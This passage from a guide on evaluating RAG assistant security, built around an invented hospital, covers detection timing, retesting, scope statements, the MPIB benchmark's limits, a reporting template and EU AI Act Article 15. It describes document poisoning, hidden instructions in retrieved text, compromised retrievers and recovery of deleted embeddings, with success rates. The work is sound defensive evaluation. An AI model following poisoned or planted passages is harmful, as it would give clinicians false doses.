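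Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on the number of edits. At the invented rate of 30 pharmacy changes a week, it would produce about 16 false alarms a year. If the vendor's nightly delivery changed 200 documents, it would produce two a night, and a single real attack would be one alarm among more than 700 that year. The first version of RAGShield raised no false alarms on Patil's 200 questions, but the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is again 1.9%. If that rate applied to edits, the pharmacy alone could have about 29 false alarms a year.

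The best test material is the hospital's own history. The team can run last year's 1,560 approved changes through the check and count how many it would have blocked. It should count urgent notices separately. If 50 of the changes were urgent notices and the check blocked 10 of them and nothing else, the overall rate would be only 0.6%, but the check would have delayed a fifth of the urgent notices.

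Guards on the answers have side effects too. When Liu and colleagues tested the guard against copying, it removed text from 7–17% of answers to ordinary questions, depending on the model, and lowered the score of 4–5% of them.

### Timing detection and recovery

Detection time had the largest effect on the hospital's estimate of harm, but a test in an isolated copy can't measure it because no staff use the copy. The hospital could safely measure it in the live system with a notice about a fictional drug. Staff would add the notice through the normal process, and months later a tester would change its dose limit without warning the people who are supposed to spot such changes. A few managers would need to know, so they could stop the exercise if it caused confusion.

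The team should record when the edit happened, when the assistant first repeated it, when somebody raised the alarm, and when the assistant last gave the false answer. The gap between the last two is the recovery time, which can be long if a cache or an old index keeps serving the text. If nobody notices within 30 days, the team should record the result as "more than 30 days", because entering 30 would make the average too low. Each exercise gives one detection time, so the hospital would need to run several, on different kinds of document, before it could replace the guess in its threat model.

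A recovery test should also check that deleted text is gone. *Ghost Vectors*, a study described by Liu and colleagues, found that embeddings marked as deleted stayed in a common type of index, and an attacker could partly reconstruct the text until somebody rebuilt the index. Changing the encryption keys reduced the score for recovered text from 0.207 to 0.000. On clinical notes, however, the attack scored only 0.009 before any defence, because the reconstruction tool couldn't handle medical language. A low score on those notes after adding a defence therefore wouldn't show that the defence worked. The tester first has to show that the attack works on the unprotected system.

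### Retesting after a change

Repeating every test after each change to the models or documents would cost too much, so the hospital needs to decide in advance which changes trigger which tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New generator or new version | Responses to false passages and hidden instructions; leakage; any filter that reads its answers |
| New embedding model | Retrieval of every current notice; planted and edited documents through the whole pipeline |
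| New document source | Who can write to it; contradiction checks; false alarms on its normal updates |
| New roles or permission rules | Forbidden documents requested from ordinary accounts; missing and wrong labels |
| New system prompt | Responses to false passages; ordinary questions |

A supplier's safety score for a generator can't replace the first row. In the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five models when tested without documents, but the least safe when one of the documents contained a harmful answer.

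Contradiction checks assume that the existing documents are true, so they can become weaker if a new source contains false documents. Patil tested the first version of RAGShield on stores that already contained false documents. No attacks succeeded when false documents made up 2% of the store, but 5.7% succeeded when they made up 5%, and 12.9% when they made up 10%. The hospital should therefore compare a new source with outside references before using it to check anything else.

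When the team retests, it should use the same notices and questions as before and count how many results changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass, since the total can stay the same despite new failures, as it did with TrustRAG. It also needs some new questions each time, because engineers gradually adjust a system to pass the ones they know. The hosting company can change the generator without any action by the hospital, so a small set of these tests should run every week, whether or not the company has announced a new version.

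## Stating what a security evaluation does and does not cover

Even if the hospital ran every test described so far, some threats would remain untested. An evaluation's scope statement lists what the team tested, what it assumed was safe and what it left out. Without one, a reader might take a good result for edited notices as evidence that the vendor's nightly delivery is safe too.

### Five statuses for a threat

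A threat can have any of five statuses in an evaluation. The examples come from the invented hospital.

| Status | Meaning | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | The team tried the attack on this system | A pharmacist's account edits a dose limit | The measured result, under the conditions of the test |
| Covered by evidence from elsewhere | Someone tested the attack on another system or version | The hosting company tested its generator against hidden instructions | Only as much as the two sets of conditions have in common |
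| Assumed not to occur | The result depends on this not happening | The administrator who creates accounts is dishonest | Nothing, unless someone has justified the assumption |
| Excluded | The team knew of the threat and left it out | The drug-interaction tool returns false results | Nothing |
| Not considered | Nobody on the team thought of it | A compromised ward computer alters clinicians' questions | Nothing, though the reader may not realise it |

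A security evaluation tests neither the threats it assumes will not occur nor those it excludes, but a threat of the first kind can undermine its results if it does occur. If the account administrator gives a pharmacist a second approver's account, the hospital can no longer rely on its test of two-person approval. A faulty drug-interaction tool would be a separate danger and would not affect the result for edited notices.

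A team can't list threats it never thought of, but it can make them easier for others to find. The hospital's grid of adversaries and components has 17 entries marked W or S, each a possible way to change an answer. If the scope statement has a status field for every entry, an overlooked entry will show up as a blank. Blanks won't reveal threats outside the grid, such as those involving the ward computer, so an outside reviewer should also write a list of threats before seeing the team's.

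To estimate how many papers their survey of RAG defences had missed, Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 1,200 records that their screening had rejected. They recovered six papers that belonged in the survey and estimated that about 27 more might exist. The hospital can't calculate a similar figure, because no one has a complete list of threats to sample from. It can still count how many of the threats the outside reviewer identified were missing from its own list.

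### Threats, policies and assumptions

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, requires a definition of the security problem, which can have three parts:

- **Threats** are harmful actions that someone or something might take against an asset, such as a pharmacist falsifying a dose limit.
- **Organisational security policies** are rules that the organisation or a regulator imposes, such as the hospital's rule that two people must approve each notice.
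- **Assumptions** concern the environment in which the product operates, including its staff, premises and network connections. The honesty of the account administrator is one.

Evaluators treat the assumptions as true, so the assumptions are, in the standard's words, "not tested in any way". The standard therefore allows assumptions only about the environment, because an evaluation exists to check claims about the product and assuming that the product works would defeat that purpose. The authors must also say what in the environment will uphold each assumption, and evaluators can object to an unrealistic one.

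The standard doesn't cover how the authors arrive at their threats and assumptions, so a careful evaluation can still address the wrong problem. The standard warns that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on how well the authors define the problem.

The 2022 edition may no longer be current. The standards seller Intertek lists that edition's international counterpart, ISO/IEC 15408-1:2022, as superseded, with a date of 19 May 2026. A team should check the latest text before citing a clause.

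### Why "trusted administrators" needs a justification

In a security evaluation, "the administrators are trusted" usually means that the evaluators didn't test what a hostile administrator could do, not that they found the administrators trustworthy. The Common Criteria standard's examples of threats include a system administrator who violates users' privacy. Its *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2024) notes that different sets of security requirements assume different levels of trust in administrators. Evaluators should therefore explain the level they chose.

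An explanation could start with the number of people involved. Up to 11 people at the hospital can change the permission labels, the index, the system prompt or the installed models. If each account carries the risk invented for the company example, the chance that someone hostile controls at least one of them during a year is about 1.1%. The hospital might accept that. The same calculation gave 97% for the company's 3,500 writers, so it would be unreasonable for the company to state that "staff are trusted".

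Accounts can also be stolen, so a background check on each administrator would justify only part of the assumption. A fuller version might read: "We assume that nobody misuses the index administrators' accounts. Both administrators log in with a hardware key, outside auditors receive an hourly checkpoint of the log, and the nightly rebuild would reveal altered embeddings." A reader can check each of these statements and will know what to reconsider if one stops being true.

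### Where the standard fits RAG poorly

If a supplier does not provide the evidence needed to evaluate its component, the standard moves the component into the environment and requires a statement that it works as intended. For the hospital, this could apply to the embedding model, the generator and the drug-interaction tool. The document editor and indexer might then pass the evaluation even though a compromised supplier could change the answers.

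It is also difficult to decide whether the documents belong to the product or to its environment. If they are part of the product, the product changes every night and the evaluation is soon out of date. If they are part of the environment, an assumption that they are accurate could exclude poisoning from the evaluation. A workable compromise is to count the rules for changing documents as part of the product and treat the documents themselves as possibly hostile input.

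The standard also treats security as a yes-or-no matter, counting the problem as solved once the product and its environment meet all their security objectives, but a generator may follow a false passage only some of the time. The standard does allow that countering a threat can mean reducing it sufficiently, so the hospital could set a maximum attack success rate as its objective, though somebody would have to decide what rate is acceptable for a false dose.

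### What MPIB measures

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark for prompt injection against medical language models and states that it is not an end-to-end evaluation of RAG security. Every test of a poisoned document begins with that document already in the prompt, so the benchmark measures the chance of harm once a poisoned document has been retrieved. It leaves out compromised retrievers, open document collections and ranking errors. It also assumes that the attacker can't change the system prompt or the model.

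An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the stage at which the test starts. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which one attack survived retrieval in 91.0% of trials, reranking in 62.5% and generation in 48.0%. A test that started after reranking would have measured a success rate of 77% (48.0 / 62.5) instead of 48%.

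Within its limits, MPIB is useful for assessing severity. A judge model rates each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). A score of 2 means the answer could mislead, and 3 means it could cause harm. The table gives results with no added defence.

| Model | Hostile question: rated 3 or 4 (%) | Hostile document: rated 3 or 4 (%) | Hostile document: rated 2 or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
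| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7 | 7.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6 | 37.5 | 59.4 |
| Meditron-70B, a medical model | 94.0 | 53.1 | 81.2 |

Hostile documents caused serious harm less often than hostile questions did, and much of the harm from documents was moderate. Counting every rating of 2 or higher as a successful attack would hide that difference and would also include some refusals. GPT-5.5 refused in 81.2% of its 64 hostile-document tests, so at least 14 of its answers must have counted both as refusals and as moderate harm.

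The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. In one comparison using hostile questions, the main judge rated 71.9% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers 3 or higher, a second judge 20.9%, and a third none. The main judge also failed to return a usable rating for 27.2% of answers across the main experiments, and the researchers counted those as unsafe. This is cautious, but it means some of the reported harm is missing data. Lee and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as definitive. The hospital shouldn't use 37.5% or 0.0% in its threat model as the chance that a generator follows a false notice.

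### A headline broader than its tests

MPIB states that it excludes the retriever, but its presentation suggests that it covers more of medicine than it does. Its opening diagram shows poisoned documents leading to serious harm in four kinds of task: general explanation, medication and dosing, emergency triage, and guidelines. An appendix table gives the number of attacks for each.

| Task | Hostile questions | Hostile documents |
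|---|---|---|
| General explanation | 0 | 34 |
| Medication and dosing | 44 | 0 |
| Emergency triage | 600 | 0 |
| Guidelines | 0 | 548 |

The benchmark therefore has no test of a poisoned document in a task classed as dosing or triage. Some poisoned documents contain altered doses, but the accompanying questions are classed as explanation or guidelines. The hospital, which is mainly worried about false doses in retrieved notices, could easily take the diagram as evidence about that threat.

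The headline total has a similar problem. MPIB contains 9,697 items, but only 582 of them (6%) involve a poisoned document. Most of the rest are harmless or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model refuse too much. Lee and colleagues disclose all these counts and explain that the zeros result from how they built the benchmark. The fault is in the summary, and a sentence beside the diagram saying which tasks include poisoned documents would correct it.

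### Exclusions that readers can act on

The survey by Xu and colleagues clearly limits its scope to risks where outside knowledge carries the threat, opens a route that ordinary language-model use doesn't have, or makes an existing threat considerably worse. It therefore includes a benchmark of instructions hidden in retrieved text but excludes one that tests only hostile prompts. Readers can look for the excluded material in general research on language-model security.

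The rule doesn't explain everything the survey omits. Experts selected 132 of the 552 works that met the criteria, and Xu and colleagues added three more by following references. They acknowledge that expert selection can introduce errors. If an attack is missing from the survey, that is therefore weak evidence that no one has studied it.

MPIB's exclusion of compromised retrievers is less helpful because it doesn't direct readers to other evidence. The hospital could use *DisarmRAG*, which tests that attack, but on trivia questions and different retrievers. The scope statement would then list the threat as "covered by evidence from elsewhere" instead of "excluded", and should mention those differences.

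Qian and colleagues are more careful than most to state what they didn't measure. They study llms.txt, a file in which a website can describe itself and list links for AI systems. For each of 15 studies they reviewed, they recorded whether a given stage of the process was measured directly, held fixed, measured with a substitute or left unmeasured. They describe the blank entries as "unmeasured rather than negative findings".

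Qian and colleagues follow the same practice in their own pilot of 120 model responses. When the model received a hostile file in full, it adopted the attacker's target in 21 of 24 responses, and one more was undecided. The rate is therefore between 88% and 92%, depending on whether the undecided response counts as safe or unsafe. When the model received only the file's web addresses, there were no known successful attacks and one undecided response, so the rate is between 0% and 4%. The pilot used fixed evidence with no live search and tested only a small part of their proposed protective design. They say that it doesn't validate the rest.

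### Rewriting a broad claim

Take the invented claim "The assistant is secure against poisoning". It could mean that nobody can add a false document, that false documents don't change the answers, or only that one filter passed one test. A bounded version, also with invented details, might read:

> On 14 September 2026, we tested an isolated copy of version 3.2 of the hospital assistant, using that day's documents. A tester with an ordinary pharmacist's account, who knew the approval rules, tried to falsify the dose limit in 80 existing notices. The test ran from the document editor to the final answer and included the approval step, index, embedding model and hosted generator. The assistant gave a false limit for 3 of the 80 notices (3.8%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 10.5%). With approval switched off, it gave a false limit for 38. We did not test deletions, changed labels, colluding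 approvers, hostile administrators, the vendor's deliveries or tampered models. The approvers knew they were taking part in a test.

The version and date are included because the documents change every night and the hosting company can replace the generator. Specifying the adversary's access makes it clear that the result doesn't apply to someone who can write to the index directly. The figure of 38 is the baseline. The last sentence matters because people may check more carefully during a test than on an ordinary day.

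Few people will copy a paragraph that long into a presentation, so the team should write its own short version before someone else shortens the result to "secure". It could read, "In September, two-person approval cut successful dose edits by one pharmacist from 38 in 80 to 3 in 80. We have not tested other ways of altering what the assistant reads."

### A one-page template

The reporting card that Xu and colleagues propose has no entry for exclusions or for the person responsible for them. The template below adds both entries. Its first part describes the test.

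| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, no broader than the result |
| System | Version of each component; date of the documents |
| Adversary | Role, access, knowledge and number of attempts |
| Path tested | The component where the test began and the one where it ended |
| Result | Trials, successes, interval, baseline and undecided cases |
| Side effects | False alarms, delays and lost answers |
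| Expiry | The date or change after which nobody should rely on the result |
| Risk accepted by | Name and signature of someone with authority over the service |

The second part has a row for every threat the team knows about but didn't test. These entries are invented.

| Threat | Status and reason | Protection for now | Owner | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in documents | Evidence from elsewhere: the hosting company tested this generator | The company's report; a scan for instructions | Head of IT | New generator version |
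| Hostile index administrator | Assumed not to occur: only two accounts, both with hardware keys | Hourly checkpoints sent to auditors; nightly rebuild | Head of information security | New administrator, or a missed checkpoint |
| False dose from the vendor | Excluded: no test feed until spring | A comparison of each delivery with the last | Chief pharmacist | Test feed available, or an unexplained change of dose |
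| Compromised interaction tool | Excluded: the contract forbids security testing | None; risk accepted for six months | Medical director | Contract renewal, or a wrong result |

The owner should be someone who can act on the problem, which the person who ran the tests often can't. A trigger should be an event that somebody will notice. "If the risk increases" is a poor trigger because no one receives an alert when that happens. Each row should also have a date by which it must be reviewed, in case the trigger never occurs. The template has no row for threats that nobody considered. Once someone thinks of one, it becomes "excluded" until the team tests it or finds other evidence.

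### Nobody can test everything

Testing only part of a system is legitimate and often the best use of limited time, because a complete evaluation may be impossible in practice. Suppose the hospital tested each of the 17 entries in its grid for two goals, a false answer and a missing one. With 80 trials for each goal and five questions per trial, it would have to examine 13,600 answers. At a minute each, checking them would take a pharmacist about 227 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat much of the work after changing a model.

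But the conclusion has to be equally narrow. In the bounded claim, approval cut successful edits by 92% (from 38 to 3). If edits by a single pharmacist make up a share c of the successful attacks the hospital expects, and approval affects no others, the overall reduction is:

`c × 92%`

If c is 30%, approval prevents about 28% of the successful attacks. The true benefit could be smaller, because an attacker who knows about the approval rule may choose another route.

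When a security evaluation doesn't cover a likely threat, the hospital can add a control that doesn't depend on the missing test, such as comparing the vendor's deliveries, or have someone with enough authority accept the risk in writing. If it can do neither, it should switch off the affected feature.

A supplier could also misuse a narrow scope by excluding every attack its product handles badly, and every sentence of its report might still be true. A buyer can guard against this by comparing the exclusions with its own threat model. If the buyer's most likely threat is excluded, the report can't support a decision to deploy, however well the supplier ran the tests.

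### How much to publish

A list of untested threats may help an attacker choose a target, but clinicians, buyers and auditors need it to judge how far they can rely on the system. A capable attacker would learn little from much of the list. Anyone could guess that a hospital buys drug information from a vendor, and the hospital's staff already know which changes nobody checks.

Xu and colleagues recommend testing each defence against an attacker who knows everything about it except its secrets, such as keys and passwords. If a defence withstands that test, publishing its design shouldn't weaken it much, because the attacker in the test already knew the design. This reasoning doesn't apply to threats the evaluation excluded, because nobody knows how the system would respond to them.

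The hospital could write two versions of the statement. The public one would name the kinds of threat it tested and those it excluded. The one for auditors and the people responsible for each risk would add the affected accounts, detection thresholds and unfixed faults. Neither version should include working attack texts. The hospital can publish more once it has fixed a fault, but it shouldn't keep an exclusion secret just because it is embarrassing, since clinicians who believe that someone has tested the vendor's deliveries may stop checking doses themselves.

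Restricting access to attack material can achieve less than it seems to. Lee and colleagues moved the hostile text from MPIB's published documents to a separate file, which users request through a form. The system approves every request automatically. This may prevent accidental exposure and leave a record of who asked, but it won't stop a determined attacker. It does let other researchers repeat the tests, which they couldn't do without the text.

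### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks for

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state their accuracy levels and the metrics used. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this purpose.

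Under paragraph 5, a high-risk system must also withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change what it produces, how well it works or what people use it for. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

The paragraph doesn't mention retrieved documents. The hospital's notices aren't training data, although a planted notice might count as an input designed to cause a mistake, and the general duty of resilience could also cover it. The pharmacist is a harder case because she is neither unauthorised nor, in the ordinary sense, a third party. A thief who used her password to make the same edit would fit the wording better. Article 15 also doesn't require a list of the threats that a security test left out, though other articles add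 documentation duties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates, depending on why a system is high-risk:

| Kind of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
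| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later date would probably apply to an EU hospital's assistant if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The FDA duties also depend on whether the assistant is a device. The Commission may limit some requirements for such products where sector law already gives equal protection. The company's document assistant is probably not high-risk unless the firm uses it for a purpose listed in Annex III.

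The rules generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market before its starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include systems in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.
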